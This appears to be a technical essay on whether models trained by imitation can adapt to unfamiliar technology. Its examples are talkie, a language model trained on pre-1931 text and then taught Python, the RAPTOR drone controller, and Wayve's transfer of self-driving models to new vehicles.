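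Training a model only on old text avoids most of this. If every document dates from before 1931, none describes a digital computer, its files or its code. Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers*, which set out the idea of a general-purpose computing machine, appeared in 1936. The computer is therefore a radically new technology to a base model trained on such text, and researchers don't have to search billions of documents for copies of the test questions.

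Some ingredients of programming existed by 1930, including ciphers, formal logic and punched-card machines. Ada Lovelace had published step-by-step instructions for Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine in 1843. The model's action space also stays the same, since it writes a program one token at a time, as it would a letter. But the notation, the rules, and the machine that the rules describe are new.

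### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

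To check that the cutoff had an effect, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was according to talkie. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable than those of earlier events. The increase was steepest for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The talkie team also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. According to the team's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, the twin has the same architecture as talkie and used the same amount of training computation. If talkie fails a test that the twin passes, the model's size can't be the reason. Talkie did worse than the twin overall on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were about level on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

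### Writing Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues then tested whether models trained on old text could learn Python, a modern programming language, from examples in the prompt. They used HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest of the function, and a test program runs it on several inputs and checks the outputs.

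The prompt also contained a few other Python functions, chosen at random, for the model to learn from. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt worked. This is a generous measure. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

With p = 0.01 that comes to 63%, and even with p = 0.001 it is nearly 10%. The model also doesn't have to identify which of its hundred programs is right, because the test program does that.

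Levine and colleagues ran the test on several pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, but one learned from pre-1931 text and the other from the web, which contains plenty of code. The models trained on old text did far worse. The scale on the published chart of scores ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models seem to have solved no more than about a quarter of the problems.

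Scores for the models trained on old text rose slowly but steadily with more training computation. However, every correct answer was either a simple one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable. The rising scores could mean that larger models are starting to combine programming ideas, or only that they are getting more reliable at one-line programs and small edits.

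The writer Robin Sloan draws a harsher conclusion in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (2026), arguing that a bright person from the 1930s could easily learn Python and that talkie shows a language model can't really do the same. But that person would presumably have weeks to learn and a computer to practise on, where they could run a program, read the error message and try again. talkie had a few examples and no feedback on whether its answers worked, which in the terms used for the van means a handful of demonstrations and no contact with the vehicle. The comparison is therefore evidence only against models of this size learning Python from a few examples, a much narrower claim than Sloan's.

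### Turning an encoder into a decoder

One of talkie's successes involved a simple cipher. The prompt contained a working function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If we number the letters from 0 for a to 25 for z, the encoder replaces letter x with

(x + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the alphabet wraps around. The letter y is number 24, and 24 + 5 = 29 leaves a remainder of 3, which is d. talkie copied the encoder and changed one character, the plus before the 5 to a minus. Its function takes d back to 3 − 5 = −2, which Python wraps around to 24, or y.

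Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, and it may. The model had to connect the word "decode" with undoing the encoder, and find the one place in an unfamiliar notation to do that. It could not have learned the notation from books written before 1931, so anything it learned about the notation came from the prompt, through in-context learning.

Luck is another possible explanation. The encoder's formula in Python contains three plus or minus signs, because the program also has to convert letters to code numbers and back. If a model copied the formula and flipped one sign at random, it would be right a third of the time, and with 100 attempts it would almost certainly succeed at least once. Levine and colleagues don't report how many of talkie's attempts at this problem were correct. Luck would be a poor explanation for 60 correct attempts, but a more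 plausible one for two or three.

The choice of programming language was also lucky. In Python, a remainder is never negative when the divisor is positive, so −2 becomes 24. In C, the remainder would be −2, and the same edit would turn d into an underscore. There is no evidence that talkie had learned this difference.

The idea behind the answer was also old. Ciphers that shift the alphabet go back to Julius Caesar, and many pre-1931 books explain that subtraction undoes addition. So even on the favourable reading, talkie expressed a familiar relation in a new notation. That is useful, and a controller for a new vehicle or headset would often need to do something similar. But it doesn't require building one new concept on top of another, as Byrnes's linear-algebra thought experiment does.

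### Learning from 100,000 recorded bug fixes

Another developer gave talkie many more examples and let its weights change. On Hugging Face, ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, describes a version of the base model fine-tuned on about 100,000 recorded sessions of software repair. The sessions come from SWE-smith, a project that plants bugs in real code. As *Training Data for Coding Assistants* explains, its creators originally had AI models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, fix the bugs over several steps, and recorded how they did it. (The description of talkie-1930-coder doesn't identify the model that produced its sessions.)

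The network was trained by behaviour cloning to imitate the recorded agent. Its input included the computer's replies, but it was not trained to predict them. If every session had filled the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, the recordings would total about 6.6 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the text talkie was trained on before.

ricdomolm tested the result on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source software. The model has to find the relevant code and change it so that a set of tests passes. It works through a program that carries out its commands and returns the output. ricdomolm, in *talkie-web-coder*, reports the same training and test for the modern twin.

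| | Trained on pre-1931 text | Trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 31, 23, 23 |
| Average | 20.0 | 25.7 |
| Score | 4.48% ± 0.69 points | 5.75% ± 1.04 points |

talkie had gone from writing single lines of Python to fixing about twenty real bugs in other people's software, although its original training had told it nothing about computers. Its average was only about six tasks below the twin's. This suggests that the demonstrations taught both models most of what they used in the test, and that the twin gained little from having read the web.

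The gap may be even smaller than it looks, or there may be none. The figures after the ± signs match the standard deviation between runs, so they are not confidence intervals. The standard error of the difference is about three tasks, and with so few runs a difference of six could easily be noise. Two of the twin's three runs solved 23 tasks, as did two of talkie's, so the twin's higher average depends entirely on its one run of 31. The runs also test only one fine-tuned copy of each model, and repeating the fine-tuning might change either score.

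But two models can get similarly low scores even when they differ a great deal. If any model that has learned to find and edit a file can solve twenty or so of the tasks, both models will solve those and fail the rest. Knowledge from the web might help only with harder tasks that neither model can solve, in which case the test would miss the twin's advantage.

Other results from the same developer suggest that this is a real concern. ricdomolm reports in *mini-coder-1.7b* that a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 400,000 sessions of a similar kind, solved 18.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and a related 4-billion-parameter model solved 26.8%. The off-the-shelf Qwen 3 4B Instruct, a general modern model, solved 4.0%. The first two models were trained on more sessions than talkie and took a somewhat different version of the test, so the comparison is rough. Still, a much smaller model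 can score several times higher than talkie's twin. The twin is a weak example of a modern model, so its score is poor evidence of how much a good modern education in programming would add.

The 100,000 sessions are demonstrations of the new technology, and the developer used them to update the model's weights, so the experiment also doesn't test whether an imitator can cope with a technology that nobody has demonstrated. talkie was like the van's controller after fine-tuning on a human driver's logs. It would still be interesting if a controller that had previously seen only horse-drawn carts learned from those logs almost as quickly as one that had seen cars.

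During the test, talkie read the output of each command before choosing the next. It may have used error messages to correct itself within a task, which would be adaptation on a small scale. But the recorded agents also responded to error messages, so talkie could have learned those responses as fixed habits. The overall score doesn't distinguish adaptation from habit.

The two experiments suggest that demonstrations work better as training data than as examples in a prompt, though they used different tests and vastly different amounts of data. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) found a similar pattern when modern models used Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages that are almost absent from ordinary training data. Fine-tuning a model worked better than giving the same model examples in the prompt. More training text also helped. On a Gleam version of HumanEval, a base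 model given further training on 28.3 million tokens scored 33.0%, compared with 24.7% for an instruction-following model fine-tuned on 3.6 million. These models could already program, but they still needed training to use a new language well. Byrnes could accept all of this, since he argues only that a model with frozen weights can't keep learning.

### Later text in the training data

A date-based test depends on keeping later text out of the training data, but talkie's data contain some text from after 1930, a problem researchers call temporal leakage. Such text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. One version of the model correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed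 several of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some accurate details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced a less obvious source of leakage in their model, TypewriterLM. The library record for a journal or other series can give the year the series began, so a 1960s volume of an old enough series can pass a filter for text up to 1913. TypewriterLM learned about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. This kind of leak is a particular problem for a test about computers, because a long-running scientific journal could bring in decades of articles about them.

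Luo and colleagues also asked several such models about 1,744 historical events and had a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, mark the answers. To pass the stricter marking, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The chat version of talkie passed on none of the 1,025 events after its cutoff. When the year wasn't required, it passed on 0.9%, or about nine events.

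These low figures don't show that the training data are clean. talkie scored zero under the strict marking even though it demonstrably contains knowledge from after 1930. It also recalled only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, so it often fails to produce facts that were very likely in its training data. Before chat training, it recalled just 2.9% of those earlier events. How much a model recalls from its training data depends heavily on how its developers trained it to answer.

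Leaks of post-1930 text would make talkie look better at programming than it should, so they can't explain its poor results on the Python test. But if a future model wrote a long, original program from a few examples, its developers would have to show that its training data contained no computing textbooks. A few stray articles hardly matter for the fine-tuned version, which was trained on 100,000 recorded sessions of modern programming.

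### Scanning errors and modern teachers

Transcription errors also make talkie look worse than it should. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to convert all of its training text from scans, and it made mistakes. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" became "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. More capable modern transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts that the model isn't supposed to see.

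The twin therefore differs from talkie in more than its knowledge of computers, since it also learned from cleaner text on different subjects. Those differences may account for some of the gap on the Python test, but nobody has measured how much. The style of the test questions can also matter. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense, in the prose of about 1800. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and talkie's barely changed. A model trained on old books may do badly on a modern test partly because the wording differs from its training text.

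Training a base model to follow instructions usually brings in modern influence too. Levine and colleagues started with question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during further training, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists after this process.

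This affects the chat version more than the coding results, because ricdomolm's fine-tuning started from the base model and the Python test only required the model to continue a piece of text. The chat version is a poor choice for testing whether a model limited to text from 1930 or earlier could learn about computers through conversation, because it has already learned from models trained on text about computers. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, also found that the chat version had trouble with tasks as simple as filling in missing words when it had to write its own answers. If it failed to follow a programming lesson, the lesson's format might be the problem.

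### TypewriterLM and the search for larger models

Luo and colleagues controlled TypewriterLM's answers more tightly. They trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. In its instruction training, every answer had to come from a historical document and could use only words from the source passage, apart from a short list of common function words. Modern models helped write some of the questions and select the examples, but they couldn't add modern vocabulary to the answers.

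Leaving out text written after 1930 makes the model weaker. The table gives the scores Luo and colleagues measured on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% |
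| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

talkie does only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth of its size. The other models trained on old text do worse. So a failure to learn programming from a few examples could come from general weakness as easily as from the strangeness of computers. An earlier cutoff makes the technology newer to the model, but it also leaves less text to learn from.

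Levine and colleagues hoped to overcome this with larger models and more text. In April 2026 they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and planned to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

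## Drones the controller had never flown

On the Python test, talkie got no feedback on whether its programs worked. A drone, by contrast, responds to every command within a fraction of a second, so its controller can start learning about it as soon as it takes off. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used imitation to train a controller that does this. The controller flies quadrotors (drones with four propellers), including ones that weren't used in its training. *RAPTOR* compares it to a driver who needs only a handful of tries to get used to the steering and brakes of an unfamiliar car.

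Fitting a quadrotor with different propellers or another type of battery often means retuning its controller. Engineers who have trained a network with RL for one aircraft usually have to measure the next one, put its measurements into a simulator and train again.

### A thousand specialists and one student

Eschmann and colleagues first generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors at random. Each had a thrust-to-weight ratio (the most its propellers can lift divided by its weight) between 1.5 and 5, and a mass between 20 grams and 5 kilograms. They also varied how sharply the aircraft could turn and how long their motors took to respond, but kept the proportions physically plausible, so heavy aircraft also had long arms.

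They then used RL to train a separate specialist network for each aircraft. Each specialist practised for a million time steps and was rewarded for staying close to its target and penalised for jerky commands and crashes. It never had to work out which aircraft it was flying, and the simulator gave it information that most real drones can't measure, such as the exact speed of each motor. All 1,000 training runs produced specialists that flew well, in about 34 hours on a laptop.

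Finally, they trained a single student network to imitate all 1,000 specialists. The student receives the drone's position, orientation, speed and rotation, along with its own previous commands, and outputs a command for each of the four motors. Nothing in this input identifies the aircraft. Training reduces the squared difference between the student's commands and those of the specialist for the aircraft the student is flying. The student is a recurrent network with only 2,084 parameters, and it carries 16 numbers from one step to the next as memory.

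For the first ten rounds of training, the specialists flew and the student learned from their flights. After that, the student flew and the specialists corrected its commands, as in DAgger, to limit compounding error. But each round used only new flights, because storing all the old ones would have taken too much memory.

The student learns purely by imitation and never receives a reward, although its teachers learned by RL. Eschmann and colleagues had first tried to train one recurrent network directly by RL on the whole range of aircraft, but saw no sign that it was converging, whereas imitation worked. Their procedure needs more than a fixed archive of recordings, though, because the experts have to be available to correct the student's own flights.

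### Why the student needs a memory

A simplified aircraft that moves only up and down shows what the memory is for. Let u be the motor command, from 0 for off to 1 for full power, and suppose that the upward acceleration in metres per second squared is

k·u − 9.8

The 9.8 is gravity, and k depends on the motors' strength and the aircraft's weight. Hovering requires u = 9.8/k. The thrust-to-weight ratio is k/9.8, so the training range of 1.5 to 5 corresponds to k from about 15 to 49.

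The controller doesn't receive k as an input. If it assumes k is 30, it sets u to 0.327. An aircraft with k = 20 then accelerates downwards at 3.27 m/s², and one with k = 40 accelerates upwards at the same rate.

Imitating several specialists doesn't help a student that has no memory. Suppose three specialists are hovering aircraft with k = 20, 30 and 40, using commands of 0.49, 0.327 and 0.245. The student receives the same input in all three cases, so it has to give the same command. The mean, 0.354, minimizes the average squared error, but with that command the first aircraft accelerates downward at 2.7 m/s², while the second and third accelerate upward at 0.8 and 4.4 m/s².

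A student with a memory can work out k from one observed acceleration. If it has just set u to 0.327 and the aircraft is accelerating downwards at 3.27 m/s², then k must be (9.8 − 3.27)/0.327, or about 20. The student can then set u to 0.49 to hover.

Ordinary feedback would also stop the fall, but the aircraft would settle below its target. Suppose a controller without memory sets u to 0.327 and adds 0.1 for every metre the aircraft is too low. The aircraft with k = 20 needs an extra 0.163 to hover, so it comes to rest 1.63 metres below the target. A controller that has estimated k can hover at the right height.

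A real quadrotor is harder to identify. Its motors take time to speed up, its thrust isn't proportional to the command, and it has to tilt to move sideways. The student therefore has to combine many readings without being given a formula. Engineers call measuring a machine's properties system identification. Eschmann and colleagues call what the student does implicit system identification because it is trained only to match the specialists' commands, not to estimate k or anything like it. It can match those commands better if its memory distinguishes one aircraft from another.

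To test whether the memory does this, they fitted a simple linear formula that predicts an aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from the student's internal state. On flights left out of the fit, the formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the ratio, with a typical error of about 0.2. Its estimates also improved over the course of a flight. However, these flights used the same 1,000 aircraft as in training. The result also doesn't show whether the student uses this information to fly.

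A controller can fly several aircraft without adapting to each one if they are similar enough. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a single racing network that flew both a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadcopter, though slightly slower than networks trained for just one of them. More variety in training made such networks more robust but slower. Eschmann and colleagues point out that this network has no memory, so it has to use the same compromise strategy for both aircraft.

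### Flights on unfamiliar aircraft

During training, Eschmann and colleagues regularly tested the student on seven simulated quadrotors that were not among the 1,000. After about 1,000 rounds, it performed well on all seven. They measured how long it stayed in the air and within safe limits, so the results show that it was stable but give little information about its precision.

They then flew the student on ten real quadrotors, with no further training. The lightest weighed 32 grams, and the heaviest 2.4 kilograms, including its load of water bottles. The student followed a figure-eight path on each, with an average error of 11 centimetres when a loop took 10 seconds and 20 centimetres when it took 5.5. On one small drone, the Crazyflie, it was nearly as accurate as a network trained specifically for that drone, with an error of 19 centimetres on the faster loop compared with 17.

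In another test, a person flew a drone by hand at 4.5 metres per second and then switched the student on in mid-air. The student's memory was blank, so it had to learn how the drone responded while moving fast, but it recovered. Its training flights had lasted only five seconds, but it flew real drones for several minutes, until their batteries ran out, with no apparent loss of performance.

Eschmann and colleagues count nine of the ten real aircraft as in-distribution, based on their thrust-to-weight ratio, how sharply they can turn, and how their motors respond. This is partly a judgement, because their list gives no thrust-to-weight ratio for six of the ten. They count the tenth aircraft as out-of-distribution because it had a flexible frame. They also tested several other departures from the training conditions.

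| Trial | Conditions in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible frame, real drone | All frames were rigid | Flew stably and followed the figure-eights |
| Three-blade propellers in place of one, two or three of the two-blade ones, real drone | All four propellers on an aircraft were identical | Stayed stable and followed set paths |
| Hard blow from below, real drone | Random outside forces, mostly mild | Tilted by more than 90° and lost height, then recovered |
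| Tool resting on top, real drone | Random outside forces, mostly mild | No lasting loss of height |
| Thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, simulation only | Ratios up to 5 | Stayed in control and followed fast paths, but with large height errors |

Recovering from a blow isn't good evidence of adaptation, because the blow doesn't change the drone and ordinary feedback could turn it upright again. The tool resting on the drone is a better test, because the drone needs more power for as long as the tool is there. A controller with feedback but no memory would sink and stay too low, like the aircraft that hovered 1.63 metres below its target, but the student returned to its original height.

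The large height errors at a ratio of 12 are what we might expect if training limits how far the student can adapt. In the simplified example, k would be about 118 and the correct hovering command 0.083. If a controller's estimate of k couldn't exceed 49, the top of the training range, it would never set a hovering command below 0.2. The real student's mistake may be more complicated, but the training range seems to matter. When Eschmann and colleagues limited the same simulated aircraft to a ratio of 5, the student followed its path very well.

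Some of the real drones also bobbed slowly up and down. Their speed readings came from external cameras, and Eschmann and colleagues suspected the readings arrived late. They reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the readings 10 to 30 milliseconds. The student estimates how strong an aircraft is from how its speed changes after each command, so late readings make the estimate wrong. Adding data from the drone's accelerometer reduced the problem substantially.

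A target that suddenly changes speed can also mislead a controller of this kind. The student receives its speed relative to the target, so a change in the target's speed looks like a sudden change in the aircraft's own speed. If the student had trained only with fixed targets, it might respond as though the motors were impossibly strong or gravity had increased. Eschmann and colleagues therefore included moving targets in half of the training tasks. The student learned how to learn about an aircraft under particular conditions, and this ability can fail when those conditions change.

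### Adapting by interpolation

The student passes the equivalent of the test with the two vans, which look the same but have different brakes. It can give different commands to two aircraft at the same position and speed because it has learned from each aircraft's earlier responses. Its weights stay fixed, so this is in-context learning.

The specialists didn't demonstrate any such learning, because each had already mastered its own aircraft. The student learned to adapt because it couldn't imitate all the specialists accurately otherwise. The same might happen with driving logs from many different cars. Byrnes could accept this result, since the student only has to find a few physical quantities, and what it learns about an aircraft fits in 16 numbers.

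But the student also relies on interpolation. Suppose it meets an aircraft with k = 27. In training, it practised on aircraft with slightly higher and slightly lower values, and learned what to do when they rose or fell. The right response to the new aircraft lies between responses it already has, so it can adapt without a demonstration on that aircraft, as long as similar ones were in the training set.

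Eschmann and colleagues wanted a range of simulated aircraft wide enough to include almost any quadrotor someone might connect to the controller. They describe their range as covering virtually all realistic quadrotors, though they also say, more cautiously, that it covers well over half of those in use.

Whether an aircraft falls inside the range depends on how we describe it. *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues, 2024) combined imitation with RL and reported successful adaptation in simulation over a range up to 16 times broader than in training. The team also flew two real quadcopters whose masses differed by a factor of 3.7 and whose propeller constants differed by more than 100. But Eschmann and colleagues note that these two drones had thrust-to-weight ratios of 3.23 and 3.62. In the simplified example, they would hover at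 31% and 28% of full power, so two aircraft with very different parts can still need almost the same commands.

The equivalent for the van that nobody has driven would be a thousand simulated vehicles with different weights, brakes and steering, each with an expert driver. A controller trained on them could plausibly learn the van's stopping distance in its first few seconds on the road. Its ability to use four independently turning wheels would probably depend on whether any of the simulated vehicles had them.

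### Other aircraft, swapped motors and human pilots

The student can't fly a drone with six propellers, because it has only four outputs. All 1,000 simulated aircraft also had flat, symmetrical frames with upward-pointing propellers, so we can't tell from these experiments how the method would work on aeroplanes, helicopters or irregular drones.

A controller can sometimes move between classes of vehicle if other software handles the differences. *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025) describes a network that learned to navigate on a simulated wheeled robot and then, unchanged, steered a real drone. The network set only the forward speed and turn rate, while the drone stayed about 1.5 metres above the ground. Other software had to keep the drone in the air, so the network could steer it much like a wheeled robot. The result covers only two routes, and the paper describes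 it as preliminary.

The experiments also don't test whether the student could discover that someone had swapped its controls. When an aircraft's motors are numbered differently, Eschmann and colleagues rearrange the student's commands to match. PX4's *RAPTOR* documentation page explains how to run the controller in that open-source autopilot and warns users to check that their motors are in the standard order. If an installer swapped the left and right motors, the student's attempt to correct a tilt would make it worse. The student never trained on such an aircraft, so it would probably crash.

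In principle, a drone's software can measure in flight how each motor affects its motion. *Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw* (2024) describes a method in which someone throws a quadrotor into the air and its software briefly runs the motors to measure their effect. *Flying a Quadrotor with Unknown Actuators and Sensor Configuration* (Blaha, Smeur and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to find the direction in which each motor pushes and the position of the motion sensor. Finding the sensor's position takes two extra throws, with someone catching the drone each time. The software uses equations of motion written by engineers, so it can fly a new aircraft without experience of a thousand similar ones, provided the aircraft obeys those equations.

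Human pilots would also be harder to imitate than the specialists. The specialists supplied 100 sets of motor commands per second and could correct any of the student's flights. People usually fly with two sticks and leave the individual motors to an autopilot. They also have different styles, so a student might mistake a cautious pilot for a sluggish aircraft. Few drones would have an expert pilot willing to correct thousands of a student's flights. RAPTOR shows that an imitator can learn to adapt when the demonstrations are nearly ideal, but it leaves open whether ordinary recordings of people would be good enough.

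### Controllers for wider families of machines

A wider range of aircraft makes the student's task much harder. Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, used RL to train controllers for drones with irregularly placed and tilted propellers. One version had a memory but received no description of the aircraft. Another also received numbers describing how each motor moves and turns the aircraft. They tested both on 1,024 simulated designs and counted how many each could fly along a set path without crashing.

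| | Six propellers | Four propellers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 38% | 58% |
| Memory and description | 85% | 80% |
| Separate controller for each aircraft | 98% | 97% |

Konstantaropoulos and colleagues conclude that memory alone isn't enough for such a wide range. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the layout of the motors. When they withheld only the motors' strength and response times from the network, the controller still flew 85% of the six-propeller designs, with slightly larger errors. The software around the network still used the aircraft's mass, and presumably the motors' strength, to convert the network's outputs into motor speeds, so this doesn't test memory alone. It may be easier for a controller to learn how strongly an aircraft responds than what each command does.

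However, a different kind of memory, or different training, might have done better. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) also used RL, on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. It tested the trained controllers in simulation on ten commercial and research robots not used in training, and scored how far each robot moved towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. A transformer that could use up to about 18 seconds of experience scored 0.96 on average. A recurrent network of the same type as RAPTOR's scored only 0.37 after the same training. With five seconds of practice before the test, the transformer's score rose to 0.98.

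LocoFormer also coped with some changes outside the range its designers had set. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, the robot tipped forwards, but within two or three seconds it was walking on its other three legs. LocoFormer had not been trained on any three-legged robot. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move forwards with large swings of the thigh. An unstable two-legged robot fell on the first attempt but walked steadily on the third, with LocoFormer using its memory of the falls.

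These are individual demonstrations without success rates, but they are stronger evidence of adaptation beyond the training family than anything in the drone tests. They aren't evidence about imitation, though, because LocoFormer learned by trial and error, and its training rewarded it for using earlier attempts to do better in later ones. It also depended on a family of robots that people had designed by hand, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such a family may be difficult for other skills. For a radically new vehicle, designers would have to include similar vehicles in the training family before anyone had built the new one.

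## Self-driving software moved to a different vehicle

Self-driving companies regularly install software developed on one vehicle in another, usually because they are replacing an old model or have a new customer who builds different cars. Several report that the move took little or no new driving data. These reports are stronger evidence about learning when the trained network has to deal with more of the new vehicle itself. RAPTOR's network commanded each of a drone's motors directly, but engineers usually put another layer of software between a driving network and the wheels.

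### The planner and the controller

The learned part, called the planner, takes in sensor data and outputs a path, which is a list of positions for the next few seconds and the time the vehicle should reach each one. A separate controller, which engineers write or tune for each vehicle, turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

In a standard simplified model of a car at low speed, following a curve of radius R requires the front wheels to turn by an angle δ, where

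tan δ = L / R

and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. For a 20-metre curve, a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres needs about 8 degrees, and a van with a wheelbase of 3.6 metres about 10. Suppose the car's steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the road wheels, and the van's turns 18. The driver then has to turn the steering wheel about 120 degrees in the car and 184 in the van. A network that copied the car driver's 120 degrees would take the van round a curve of about 31 metres instead of 20, and probably off the road. But a planner that outputs a path can ask for the same curve in both vehicles without knowing the wheelbase or the steering ratio.

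The controller can compensate for a change in the vehicle's mass in much the same way. To slow down at 2 m/s², a 2,000-kilogram car needs 4,000 newtons of braking force and a 3,000-kilogram van needs 6,000. If the van is slowing less than planned, the controller brakes harder. It can also make up for a modest loss of tyre grip by steering a little more when the vehicle runs wide.

A controller can't make a vehicle exceed its physical limits, though. A van with a minimum turning radius of 6.5 metres can't follow a curve with a 5.5-metre radius, and no vehicle can fit through a gap narrower than its body. A vehicle travelling at speed v with a maximum deceleration of a needs a distance of at least v²/2a to stop. At 50 km/h that is 12 metres if a is 8 m/s², but 19 metres if a wet road or weak brakes reduce it to 5 m/s². A planner that assumes the shorter distance will start braking seven metres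 too late. The planner therefore has to account for mass and grip once the vehicle gets near its limits.

The planner also has to adjust to the new camera positions. On flat ground, a kerb that appears 8 degrees below the horizon is 10 metres away from a camera 1.4 metres up, but 15 metres away from one 2.1 metres up. A network that had learned to judge these distances only for the lower camera would underestimate them by a third in the van.

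The controller thus handles most of the change in dynamics and action space, two of the four kinds of change a new device can bring. This works because people measured the vehicle and tuned the software to match.

### Wayve's cars and vans

Dickmann (2025) writes in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* that older self-driving systems used a chain of separately engineered stages, and that each new vehicle model effectively reset part of the engineering and safety work. Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to car makers, tries to avoid this by training one large network on data from many vehicles. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed with a description of the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a giant neural network in the middle. The description doesn't specify whether "motion"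 means a path or something closer to pedal commands.

In September 2022 Wayve announced that a single model could drive both a passenger car and a van (Brook-Jones, *Wayve enables autonomous driving across multiple vehicle types with single AI*, 2022). Both vehicles carried the same six cameras, but the van's sat higher and at different angles, according to ForkLog's *Startup develops AI model to control different vehicle types*, which summarises an article in *Technology Review*. The van was also larger and heavier. ForkLog reports that the model took 80 hours to learn to drive the van, which seems to mean time in simulation but could mean hours of driving data. A Wayve safety operator said the van did well in London's narrow streets.

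Wayve published more figures in early 2025, after taking its software from Britain to the United States. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model performed poorly at first, with no American training data, but improved fivefold after 100 hours of it and "40X" after a further 400. Wayve's press release, published by Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, says that the company collected the 500 hours in eight weeks and that the model then came close to its performance in Britain. When Wayve moved the model to a new type of vehicle, it improved eightfold after 100 hours of data from that vehicle.

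These numbers come only from Wayve, and neither account defines the measure. If it is the distance between interventions by a safety driver, an eightfold improvement could mean going from 2 kilometres to 16 or from 100 to 800. The "40X" figure could compare the final model with either the first attempt or the model after 100 hours. If it is the latter, the total improvement would be 200-fold.

The eightfold figure suggests that the model had a lot left to learn about the new vehicle. If the vehicle's similarity to earlier ones and a well-tuned controller had been enough, 100 hours of extra data should have made little difference. The result shows that a broadly trained network can learn a new vehicle from a few days' worth of driving data. This is useful to car makers, but the network learns through a weight update rather than by adapting on the road.

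In another example from the interview, Kendall says Wayve's engineers first got access to a Nissan vehicle, and first drove in Tokyo, only four months before journalists rode in that vehicle there. He attributes the speed to training on data from many countries, vehicles and sensor arrangements. His explanation is mostly an argument for interpolation. He says that with unlimited training data such a system would amount to a lookup table, though he considers that neither affordable nor technically feasible.

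Published results are more detailed for new roads than for new vehicles. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model through 90 cities without retraining, for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities (about 13). But it doesn't say how often the supervisors had to take over.

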